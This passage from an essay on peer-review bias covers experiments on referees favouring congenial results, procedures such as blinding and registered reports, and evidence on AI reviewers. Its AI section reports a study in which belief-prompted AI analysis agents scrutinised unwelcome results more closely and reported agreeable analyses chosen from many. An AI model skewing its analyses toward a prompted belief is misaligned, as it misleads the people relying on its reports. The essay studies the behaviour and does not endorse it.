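This trial tested whether reviewers preferred positive results, which isn't quite the same as preferring results they agreed with. Doctors were still debating which antibiotic regimen was better, and the team did not divide reviewers by what they believed. Some reviewers may have thought a no-difference result less useful, or suspected that the antibiotic study was too small to detect a real benefit, and either could reasonably lower their recommendation. But neither explains why reviewers overlooked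 errors in the positive version that were equally visible in both.

Mahoney, like Emerson and colleagues, sent referees only manuscripts that contained errors. The experiments therefore cannot show whether referees who agreed with a finding were worse at telling flawed work from sound work or were just more lenient. Either would let more errors through in the work that referees liked.

Science News also describes an experiment in which Povl Riis, a former editor of a Danish medical journal, sent Scandinavian reviewers a paper either in English or in their own language. Reviewers overwhelmingly rated the English version as stronger, and they more often missed the errors that Riis had planted in it. The findings were the same in both languages, so agreement with them cannot explain the difference. A good impression can apparently make referees less critical, whatever produces it. Mahoney suspected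 something similar when he found that, in the two groups with clear results, referees' ratings of methodology closely tracked their recommendations.

### Referees from both sides of a dispute

Recruiting referees with opposing beliefs gives researchers stronger evidence that belief affects their judgement. A result that fits one group's beliefs will then conflict with the other's, whereas a weaker manuscript should do worse with both groups.

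In 1975, two years before Mahoney's paper, Abramowitz and colleagues wrote a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students, and made a second version that swapped the two groups in the results and discussion. More liberal and less liberal referees each read one version. Their politics sometimes affected whether they thought the report worth publishing, but made little difference to their ratings of it on specific criteria of scientific quality.

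In Mahoney's experiment, by contrast, the rating of methodology changed as well. In the earlier experiment, bias seems to have entered mainly when referees turned their assessment into a verdict. If so, a referee could fill in a checklist fairly and still reject the paper for its conclusion, and an editor who saw only the checklist would not detect the bias.

In 1993 J. J. Koehler published a survey on a dispute with stronger feelings on both sides, between parapsychologists, who study claims of telepathy and similar abilities, and sceptics, who doubt them. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he sent a questionnaire and an invented telepathy study to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists and about 39 sceptics replied.

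Koehler varied both the result and the quality of the study, much as the four-version design for testing AI reviewers does. Half the reports found evidence of telepathy and half did not. The better studies chose their targets more carefully, separated the sender from the receiver more securely and used judges who did not know the right answer. Both camps gave higher ratings to studies that supported their own beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant.

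In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. The sceptics also showed the larger bias in this survey, so a referee can favour congenial results and still respond to quality. However, the comments were mostly negative for both kinds of study, and across all respondents the better one did not attract significantly fewer complaints. About two-thirds of the people Koehler approached didn't reply, and those who did knew that the study was hypothetical.

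Other psychologists have asked people for their beliefs directly instead of inferring them from a journal or mailing list. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 participants predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Participants who predicted correctly rated the methodology more highly and found the results more important and interesting, which suggests that agreement affected their whole impression of the study.

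Edwards and Smith (1996) discuss a likely explanation that other psychologists had proposed after experiments on opinions about the death penalty. People tend to accept an argument at face value if it fits their beliefs, and to look for faults in it if it doesn't. This would explain which referees noticed the accidental error in Mahoney's manuscript, since a referee who expects to find something wrong has a reason to count the children.

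### Smaller effects in later studies

A more recent experiment, *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020), found a weaker preference. Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz organised a psychology conference in 2015 and slipped an invented abstract in among the real submissions. They gave 127 reviewers different versions of it, varying whether the main result was statistically significant and whether the study was original or a replication.

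Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that reviewers rated the version of an abstract that reported a significant result about one point higher on a ten-point scale. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and originality made no difference. Elson and colleagues thought the preference was too small to have much effect on which abstracts the conference accepted.

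The researchers had registered the experiment's design in advance, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. But their reviewers were unusual, because the organisation behind the conference supported open science and its members probably knew more than most about the neglect of null results. The abstracts were also limited to 300 words, which could have increased the effect, because reviewers had little besides the result to judge, or reduced it, because suspicious reviewers had no detailed methods to check for mistakes. Like the antibiotic trial, the experiment tested whether reviewers preferred positive results and did not measure whether they agreed with the findings.

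*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) describes the closest modern counterpart to Mahoney's accidental error. As part of their applications, more than 1,000 candidates for research posts at the World Bank analysed data from an invented teaching programme, after reading that six similar programmes had raised test scores. The data files used 99 for a missing score, and the accompanying notes explained this. A candidate who overlooked the code would treat 99 as a real score and get a wrong answer.

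Ferman and Finamor controlled whether the mistake made the programme look harmful or helpful. Each applicant analysed two states in turn. For half the applicants, the mistake made the programme look harmful in the first state and helpful in the second, and for the other half the order was reversed. The correct estimate in both states was close to zero. If surprise prompts people to check their work, more applicants should have found the mistake when the programme looked harmful.

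The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, the statistical procedure the task required. In the first state, 7.8 percent of those with the expected result noticed the mistake, compared with 8.8 percent of those with the surprising one. Ferman and Finamor had planned this comparison in advance, and chance could easily have produced the difference. They then looked at applicants who noticed the mistake only in the second state. These were 0.5 percent of those whose second result was expected and about 2 percent of those whose second result was surprising.

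Combining the two comparisons gives an increase in the detection rate of 1.4 percentage points, or about 18 percent of the original rate (p = 0.05). This is some evidence that surprise helps people find errors, but it depends on an analysis added after the experiment. The difference is also much smaller than Mahoney's 46 points. More than nine in ten applicants missed the mistake whatever result it produced. Better programmers noticed it more often, but there was no sign that surprise affected them less.

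The task differed from refereeing because the applicants were checking their own work, but referees depend on that earlier check. One research team described on Stanford's reproducibility website a coding error that had inflated a value in the direction the team expected. They used the term "bug-hacking" for the tendency to find bugs mainly when the results contradict a hypothesis. A referee of such a paper sees a plausible number and has even less reason to look for the bug.

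Studies of real submissions are more reassuring. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008), in *Publication Bias in Orthopaedic Research*, examined 855 manuscripts sent to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, whose reviewers later showed the larger bias in the antibiotic experiment. The journal accepted 21.3 percent of manuscripts with positive findings and 23.0 percent of the others. The difference was not significant, even after adjusting for the quality of the evidence and other characteristics. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that positive studies submitted to the medical journal *JAMA* had 1.3 times other studies' odds of publication after similar adjustments, but the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly double.

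These records do not show that the referees were impartial. Researchers may submit null results only when the study is unusually good, in which case equal acceptance rates would hide a bias against null results. Editors may also overrule referees or discount their objections. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, which followed drug trials submitted to eight medical journals, also examined the whole editorial process and did not isolate the reviewers' contribution. An experiment can isolate the referees because it holds the manuscript fixed, but it shows only how they treat that manuscript. The evidence is consistent with a real preference among referees that is often modest, varies between journals and does not always affect the final decision.

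### What a surprising result justifies

It seems reasonable for referees to ask for more evidence when a finding is unexpected, because a claim that contradicts much earlier evidence is more likely to be false than one that agrees with it. Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, notes that almost all sceptics of telepathy have argued this way, and warns that inconsistent standards could damage the integrity of research. *Entertaining without endorsing* (2018) uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, to argue that scientists can reasonably disagree about such claims. It recommends a low bar for taking them seriously and a very high one for accepting them.

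In its simplest form, the theorem says

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an experiment finds an effect 80 percent of the time when the effect exists and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. A referee who began with even odds should now think the claim 94 percent likely, while one who gave it a 1 percent chance (odds of 1 to 99) should now give it about 14 percent (odds of 16 to 99).

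The second referee is right to keep doubting the conclusion, but the two referees have no reason to disagree about the methods, because both used the same likelihood ratio. Prior belief enters the calculation once, in the odds before the study. If the doubtful referee marks the methods down as though the ratio were only 2, they count the same doubt twice. An editor who started with even odds and trusted that rating would end up 67 percent confident in the conclusion instead of 94, because the rating includes the referee's doubt about the conclusion.

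A defender could answer that referees never know the true ratio. A paper describes what the researchers meant to do, and a surprising result may be a sign that something went wrong. This is a good argument, and a larger example shows how much it justifies. Suppose a referee reads 1,000 papers and correctly predicts the true answer 90 percent of the time. Sound studies reach the true answer 95 percent of the time, but 200 of the papers have a hidden flaw, such as mislabelled data, that makes their result no better than a coin toss.

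| | Expected result | Surprising result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 688 | 112 |
| Papers with a hidden flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Share with a hidden flaw | 13% | 47% |

A surprising paper is nearly four times as likely to have a hidden flaw, so the referee has good reason to ask for the data and code, or to say that the finding needs replication. But the higher risk doesn't justify a lower rating for the methods as described, because the description is the same whichever way the result comes out. It also doesn't excuse missing an error that is visible in the text. The referees in Mahoney's experiment could have found the problem with the sample by counting the children, without having to infer it from the results.

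The table also shows the harm when referees check work they agree with less carefully. Half of the flawed papers have expected results, because a coin toss is as likely to give an expected result as a surprising one. A referee who examines only the surprising papers will miss all 100 of these, and each will appear to confirm what the referee already believed.

The defender might tolerate this because most of those 100 conclusions are true anyway. That holds only if the referees' beliefs are as reliable as they suppose. If all 1,000 papers instead test one claim about which the whole field is wrong, 760 of the 800 sound papers report the surprising truth and only 40 report the expected answer. The 200 flawed papers still divide evenly between the two. Of the 140 papers with expected results, 100 have a hidden flaw (71 percent), compared with 100 of the 860 surprising ones (12 percent). The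 papers that agree with the referees now most need checking, but the referees can't tell, because they don't know that they are wrong.

If those referees accept 80 percent of the expected results and 40 percent of the surprising ones, they accept 112 papers that support the mistaken belief and 344 that contradict it. Papers supporting the belief make up 14 percent of the submissions but about 25 percent of the accepted papers. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI reviewer that had learned the field's belief from its training data.

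A surprising result, such as one in telepathy research, can also be a reason to doubt the methods that produced it. *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, observes that parapsychologists can produce experimental evidence for psychic phenomena about as easily as other scientists can for ordinary ones. If psychic phenomena do not exist, the usual methods can produce convincing evidence for something false, and presumably also for false claims that nobody finds surprising. A sceptic who accepts this argument has reason to raise the standard for every paper that uses those methods, including the ones with welcome conclusions.

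## Review procedures that were tested on human referees

Journals have tried to make referees more careful by training them, hiding authors' names, handing out checklists and bringing in statisticians. Some of these procedures help a little, but few trials have measured whether referees became better at telling sound papers from unsound ones.

A procedure may lead referees to write better reviews, find more errors, or let fewer wrong papers through, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. An editor may value a detailed, courteous review that misses the fatal flaw, and a referee who finds the flaw may still recommend acceptance. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 24 randomised trials. Thirteen of them measured the quality of the reviews, and only three counted the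 errors that referees detected. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), an earlier meta-analysis of 22 trials at biomedical journals, found none that had checked whether a recommendation to reject was related to the quality of the published study.

### How many errors referees find without help

The best baseline comes from the BMJ, a British medical journal, where 607 referees agreed to review the same three papers several months apart. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, and the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into it. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that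 not everyone reviewed all three papers, but each had between 418 and 522 referees.

Referees most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial divides its participants into groups. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on referees to find most major errors, especially those concerning a study's context.

On average, a referee found about 30 percent of the major errors. If a paper contained only one error of typical difficulty, a referee would miss it about seven times in ten, and two referees working independently would both miss it about half the time. The true detection rate could be somewhat higher, because some referees may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. The referees also knew the papers were part of a study, which might have made them more or less careful. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a worse result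 from another field. In an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

Most referees at the BMJ recommended rejecting the papers. Among those who received no training, 76 percent recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found only 2.13 of its nine major errors. A referee can miss seven of nine serious errors and still reach the right verdict. If a polished paper's only serious error is that its abstract doesn't match its table, a referee who misses that error has no other serious error to base a rejection on.

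Referees who noticed the biased randomisation were more likely to reject. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper had reported this error, compared with less than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. So some referees probably saw a serious fault in the design and still thought the paper publishable, perhaps after revision.

### Training and mentoring

The BMJ papers were part of a trial of referee training, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). After reviewing the first paper, one group of referees attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received similar material to study at home, and a third received no training. The trial compared the groups on the second paper, two to three months after the training, and on the third about six months later.

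| | Home study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of reviews of the second paper (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |

Trained referees found about one more error in the second paper than untrained ones. By the third paper the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for how well each referee had done at the start. The reviews barely improved, and neither group reached the 0.4-point gain that Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

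The effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the third paper, 91 percent of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74 percent of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so the higher rate could mean that referees had become more discerning or merely harsher. On the bell curves used to define discernment and leniency, a rise in rejections from 76 to 92 percent corresponds to a threshold shift of 0.7 standard deviations. If nothing else had changed, a referee who used to reject 20 percent of sound papers would now reject about 44 percent of them. The trial had no clean copies, so nobody knows how much discernment and severity each contributed to the change.

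The figures probably also overstate the average referee's performance, because referees who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer of its errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67) and had recommended rejection less often.

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* has tried more personal kinds of training. In one trial, new referees discussed each review with a senior colleague before submitting it. In others, referees received the editor's rating of their work. Bruce and colleagues pooled these trials with the one at the BMJ and found no overall improvement in the quality of reviews, although results varied considerably between trials. The *Annals* trials measured quality by editors' ratings, so they show little about whether mentoring helps referees find errors.

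Longer training may work better. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* notes that referees with a background in statistics or epidemiology tend to get higher ratings from editors, and suggests calibrating referees on test manuscripts so that they learn how many faults they miss. That seems sensible, since most of the referees in the BMJ trial expected their training to improve their reviews and had no way of checking. But people who choose to study statistics may already be unusually careful readers, and a trial would have to separate the effect of their education from that of traits they already had.

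### Hiding names and signing reviews

In single-blind review, referees know who wrote a paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from referees, to stop a famous name from making weak work look credible.

Kanu Okike, a surgeon who also worked on the study of 855 orthopaedic manuscripts, tested this with an invented paper about communication and safety during surgery. The paper contained five planted errors and listed as its authors two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions. It went to referees at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, whose referees had shown the smaller preference for positive findings in the antibiotic experiment. Sixty-two referees reviewed it with the names visible and 57 reviewed it without them.

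HealthDay (2016) reported that 87 percent of the referees who saw the authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who did not. The referees who saw the names also rated the paper about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories, including the methods. But both groups found, on average, fewer than one of the five errors. Okike said in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that the errors were meant to be subtle and that referees may have been concentrating on larger issues.

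Hiding the names therefore removed an irrelevant reason to like the paper but gave referees no new reason to doubt it, and more than two-thirds of them still wanted to accept it. Like the training trial, the experiment had no sound version of the paper for comparison. It also compared famous names with no names but not with unknown names, so it does not show whether referees favored prestigious authors or trusted any named author more than an anonymous one.

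Earlier trials had been less clear. In 1998 the BMJ sent 420 referees a paper with planted errors, hiding the authors' names from some and asking some to sign their reviews. Referees reported about two weaknesses, and neither change affected that number. Referees who were not shown the names were, if anything, less likely to recommend rejection, the opposite of what Okike found. Authors' names can presumably count against a paper as well as for it, so the effect of hiding them will depend on whose they are.

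Referees can also often work out who wrote a paper. In a 1990 trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, blinding hid the authors' identities from only 73 percent of referees, though editors still rated the blinded reviews higher (3.5 against 3.1 out of 5). Bruce and colleagues pooled this trial with others and found no clear effect of blinding on review quality or rejection rates, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. As they point out, the purpose of blinding is fairness, which these measures don't capture.

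Asking referees to sign their reviews is meant to make them more accountable. In the pooled trials, it raised review quality slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but cut the odds that a referee would recommend rejection by 44 percent. If half of referees would have recommended rejection anonymously, about 36 percent would do so under their own names. The size of this effect varied a great deal between trials, but it clearly shows that reviews can improve while referees become less willing to reject. A likely cause, mentioned by Aczel and colleagues, is that referees may fear retaliation from powerful authors. An editor worried about letting wrong papers through therefore has reason to hesitate before asking for signed reviews, though one who wants more courteous reviews might welcome them.

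### Checklists and statistical referees

A referee who reads without a plan may not think to ask how researchers chose their participants or what happened to those who dropped out. A reporting guideline lists the information that a paper of a given type should contain, and a checklist based on it prompts the referee to look for each item.

The Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* ran two trials of such checklists, covering 152 manuscripts in total. Bruce and colleagues estimated the combined improvement in the final manuscripts at 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a slight worsening to a moderate gain. According to Aczel and colleagues, more recent randomised studies in medicine found that reminding referees to apply reporting guidelines had no effect. A trial at the journal PLOS ONE, published in 2019, tested a checklist for authors instead. It covered nearly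 1,700 manuscripts on animal research, and some authors had to complete a checklist based on ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for such studies. No accepted paper in either group complied fully with the guideline.

Even a checklist that everyone followed would have a limited effect on wrong conclusions. The invented honesty paper would do well on most reporting checklists, because it states how many questions the researchers used, where they came from and how the chatbot scored on each set. A checklist could catch the overclaim in the paper's abstract only if it required the referee to compare the main claim with the result for each group. The referee would still have to judge whether the difference was serious enough to reject the paper.

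The most promising result in Bruce and colleagues' analysis came from adding a referee who mainly looked for misused or misreported statistics. *Medicina Clínica* tested this in two trials, with 105 manuscripts in the pooled analysis. The final papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paper with a statistical referee would score higher than about 72 percent of papers without one.

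That is a respectable effect, but it comes from one research team at one journal, and one of the two trials analysed only 43 of the 82 manuscripts that entered it. The team's 34-item scale measures how fully and clearly authors describe their research, not how good the research is, so a clear account of a badly designed study can score well. Better reporting helps later readers find mistakes, which may be reason enough to hire a statistician, but the trials do not show that the statisticians kept wrong papers out.

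Adding another general referee is a different remedy, aimed at the disagreement between individual readers. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the ratings of two referees of the same paper had an average correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If *r* is this correlation, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of *k* referees:

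reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With two referees per panel, the result is 0.51, and with four it is 0.67. Larger panels would therefore make decisions less dependent on who happened to review the paper. But a reliable panel can still be consistently wrong, because averaging cancels out the referees' individual quirks but not the beliefs they share with their whole field. Adding a statistician may help more than adding a third or fourth specialist in the paper's topic, because the statistician checks something that the specialists tend to skip.

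### Hiding the results

None of these procedures stops referees from going easy on a finding they hope is true. Mahoney proposed results-blind review to prevent this. Registered reports take the idea further by having researchers submit their plan before collecting data. If referees approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study however it turns out. Referees then read the finished paper to check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data.

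Bruce and colleagues' meta-analysis contains no trial of either procedure. It also leaves out experiments on bias, such as those that compare referees' reactions to positive and negative results, because it covers attempts to improve review. The trials of procedures therefore provide very little evidence about the bias that Mahoney described, and Mahoney's group of referees who saw no results remains one of the few direct tests. Those referees noticed the accidental error less often than referees who disagreed with the findings, so hiding the results may remove the extra vigilance that unwelcome findings provoke as well as the laxity that welcome ones encourage.

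We can use the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 200 of them with a hidden flaw, to see when this exchange is worthwhile. Suppose again that referees who know the results accept 80 percent of papers with expected findings and 40 percent of papers with surprising ones. Results-blind referees accept the same total number, but can't favour either kind.

| | Flawed share of accepted papers, results visible | Flawed share of accepted papers, results hidden |
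|---|---|---|
| Referees' beliefs are right 90% of the time | 17% | 20% |
| The whole field is wrong about the claim | 26% | 20% |

Hiding the results lets slightly more flawed papers through when referees' beliefs are reliable, but the benefit when the field is wrong is larger than this harm. With the results hidden, the figure is 20 percent in both cases, because acceptance no longer depends on what referees believe. Referees who don't know which situation they are in might reasonably prefer to review without seeing the results.

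A more basic limitation of results-blind review is that referees can't check whether a paper's results support its conclusion. The honesty paper goes wrong only in what it claims from its results, so a referee who sees only its question and methods should approve it, and someone still has to compare the results with the claim.

Registered reports provide for that second reading, and they also weaken the motive for overclaiming. Researchers who are guaranteed publication have less to lose by reporting that the gain disappeared on new questions. In 2021 the psychologists Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers, and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the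 gap. The comparison still suggests that registered reports let unwelcome results through, but it doesn't show how often their conclusions are sound.

### Imagining the opposite result

A simpler procedure lets referees see the results. At each step, they ask whether they would have judged the methods equally good or bad if the study had found the opposite. This is a mental version of the matched manuscripts that Mahoney sent out.

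In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions for reducing bias on students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read studies on whether it deters murder. Those who received no special instruction judged the studies that agreed with them to be better done. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference, but telling them to consider the opposite result removed the bias. This may be because people who already think they are being fair see nothing to correct, whereas considering the opposite result gives them a specific task.

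Imagining the opposite result could help a referee judge the honesty paper. A referee who hopes that the training works may accept the average of 72 percent without checking it further. If the referee imagines instead that honest answers had fallen to 36 percent on practised questions and stayed at 60 percent on new ones, it is easy to object that the training changed only the answers to questions the chatbot had seen. That objection applies equally to the real result.

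However, the students were not referees, and the experiment measured how they rated the studies, not how many mistakes they found. Bruce and colleagues list no trial of the instruction at a journal. The instruction also depends on the referee making an honest effort every time, whereas hiding the results works even if the referee makes no such effort.

### Breaking the judgement into steps

Another way to find out where review goes wrong is to have referees write down the judgements that lead to their verdict. For *STRICTA*, Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024) interviewed two experienced biomedical researchers and turned their account of how they assess a paper into a sequence of 45 steps. In some steps the reader extracts information, such as the results shown in a figure, and in others draws an inference, such as whether those results are plausible. Just over 40 biomedical researchers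 and postgraduate students then worked through the sequence on 22 real preprints, and at least three people assessed each preprint.

The referees agreed only moderately on the yes-or-no questions (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their written answers were most alike when they had to extract information from the paper and least alike when they had to draw on their own knowledge of the field. This suggests that much of the disagreement between referees comes from differences in what they know, and that a fixed set of questions can't remove it.

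Dycke and colleagues next used a statistical model of how the yes-or-no answers led to the verdict to estimate how much changing each answer would change the chance of a positive verdict. If a referee agreed that the conclusions fully answered the research questions, that chance rose by 37 percentage points. It rose by 20 points if the referee found the writing clear and concise, the same increase as for finding the conclusions relevant to the field. Whether the referee thought the results were reported adequately for the methods made essentially no difference.

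The paper concludes that readers favour well-phrased papers regardless of their scientific content, which goes a little further than the evidence. Nobody rewrote a paper to see whether the verdict changed. The estimate comes from simulated answers and assumes that a judgement about clarity influences the verdict, never the other way round. But readers who already like a paper may be more willing to call it clear, just as Mahoney's referees rated methods more highly when they wanted to accept the manuscript. A real effect of clarity is still plausible, and writing a separate answer about style did not keep style out of the final verdict.

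Dycke and colleagues used the same sequence to test whether language models could assist a referee. They gave four models a paper and a person's verdict, and asked them to reconstruct the yes-or-no answers that led to it. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, people matched one another at 0.80. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.72 when it built on its own earlier answers, because a mistake at one step carried over to the next. Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers gave it the person's earlier answers instead. The other three models improved by more.

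This is encouraging for review procedures in which a person corrects the model as it goes. But a simple majority baseline scored 0.85 on the same test, so GPT-4o's advantage was small. The correction was also simulated, using stored human answers instead of a live referee. More importantly, the score depends on agreement with the person, whether or not the person was right. An assistant would score very well if it adopted a referee's mistaken view of a paper the referee liked and supplied reasons for that view.

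In a much larger, randomised experiment at ICLR in 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, the organisers offered some referees AI feedback on reviews they had written for the conference. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27 percent of the referees updated their reviews, which grew by 80 words and which evaluators judged more informative. Referees also took a more active part in the discussion with authors. These changes improve the review as a document, but a referee who had missed the flat row in the honesty paper's table could follow advice to be more specific, add 80 useful words about something else, and still recommend acceptance.

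Aczel and colleagues suggest adding structure later, when the editor turns the reviews into a decision. The editor would rank objections by what they threaten, starting with whether the logic of the design can answer the research question. A failure there can justify rejection even if only one referee noticed it. Problems that a revision can fix, such as a small sample, rank lower, and missing discussion of other studies ranks lower still. Aczel and colleagues say that many referees pass over the design's logic in favour of details, and that editors often forward the reviews without sorting them. An editor following this scheme could treat the ninth of twelve comments on the honesty paper as decisive. The scheme needs editors who can recognise such a comment, and they present it as a proposal that still needs testing.

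In the table below, a higher rejection rate means only that referees' verdicts changed, because the trials did not establish whether referees became better at telling sound papers from unsound ones.

| Procedure | Failure it targets | Strength of evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | Missing errors in methods | One large trial with planted errors | About one more major error found out of nine, fading within months; more rejections |
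| Mentoring and feedback | Superficial reviews | Several small trials at one journal | No clear gain in review quality |
| Hiding authors' names | Trusting prestigious authors | Several trials, two with planted errors | Acceptance 19 points lower for famous authors in one trial; no more errors found |
| Signed reviews | Careless or unfair reviews | Seven trials with varying results | Slightly better reviews; odds of recommending rejection 44% lower |
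| Reporting checklists | Overlooking missing information | Several trials, mostly measuring reporting | Little or none |
| Statistical referee | Missing misused statistics | Two small trials at one journal | Reporting better by 0.58 standard deviations; errors found not measured |
| Results-blind review and registered reports | Favouring congenial findings | Mahoney's small experiment and comparisons of published papers | Far more unsupported hypotheses in print; effect on soundness unknown |
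| Considering the opposite result | Favouring congenial findings | Experiment with students | Removed the bias in ratings; untested at journals |
| Step-by-step assessment with AI help | Skipped or muddled judgements | Simulation based on human answers | Models agreed more with the referee; effect on errors unknown |
| AI feedback on reviews | Vague reviews | One very large trial | 27% of referees revised; reviews 80 words longer and more informative |

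## Whether AI reviewers favour conclusions they already believe

No published experiment appears to have given AI reviewers the same study with its results reversed, as Mahoney did with human referees. The available evidence is indirect and comes from logic puzzles, a guessing game, forecasts of experimental results, and tests in which researchers told a model what to believe.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

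The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of AI agents that analyse data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data on four disputed questions and varied only a short paragraph stating a belief. On whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, some agents received an anti-immigration view and others a pro-immigration one. All the agents were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

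Anti-immigration AI agents tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, and pro-immigration agents tended to report that it increases support. The gap was 72 percent as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real connection between immigration and support for welfare.

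In the logs, an agent's belief affected how closely it questioned a result. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran similar simple analyses and found mostly negative effects. The anti-immigration agent described the effects as consistent, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and set out to adjust for this. People also tend to question unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. However, these agents were working as authors rather than reviewers, and their beliefs came from a prompt.

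A separate AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, then checked the 160 reported analyses for major errors in method. It passed 137 of them, and its pass rates for the two sides did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. The reviewer worked from a summary of each analysis that, as Miao and colleagues describe it, covered the variables, sample and statistical model but left out the result. The similar pass rates therefore can't show whether it would favour conclusions it already believed. They do show a weakness of results-blind review, because the reviewer could not tell that an agent had tried 100 analyses and picked an agreeable one. To expose such choices, Miao and colleagues suggest having agents run thousands of defensible analyses and checking how extreme the reported result is among them, which cost about $100 for the immigration question.

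A reviewer that sees the results may give them too much weight. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) describes how a model can identify possible flaws in an improvised experiment and still conclude that the experiment worked, because the manuscript claims a good outcome. But without a matching manuscript that reports failure, nobody can tell whether the model would have treated the same flaws more severely.

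### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable when the question is whether the conclusion follows. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) give this example in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

> All flowers need water.
> Roses need water.
> Therefore roses are flowers.

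The conclusion is true but does not follow, because other things besides flowers need water. The mistake is easier to see in an argument of the same form with a false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects.

Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. The models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) than when it didn't. The gap was under 2 points for the strongest models and reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

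The largest gaps may have another cause. Half of the arguments used made-up words such as "blargs", and the test counted their conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of its content, would therefore score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, a gap of 52 points.

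Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) avoid this problem in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* by measuring the effect of believability separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaging the two, so a model that rejects everything scores zero. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step.

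| | Valid arguments rejected | Invalid arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, believable conclusion | 0% | 68% |
| Immediate answer, unbelievable conclusion | 39% | 98% |
| Step by step, believable conclusion | 1% | 87% |
| Step by step, unbelievable conclusion | 7% | 100% |

The model accepted more arguments, both valid and invalid, when the conclusion was believable. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average effect of believability from 35 points to 10. For the newer Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to about 1.

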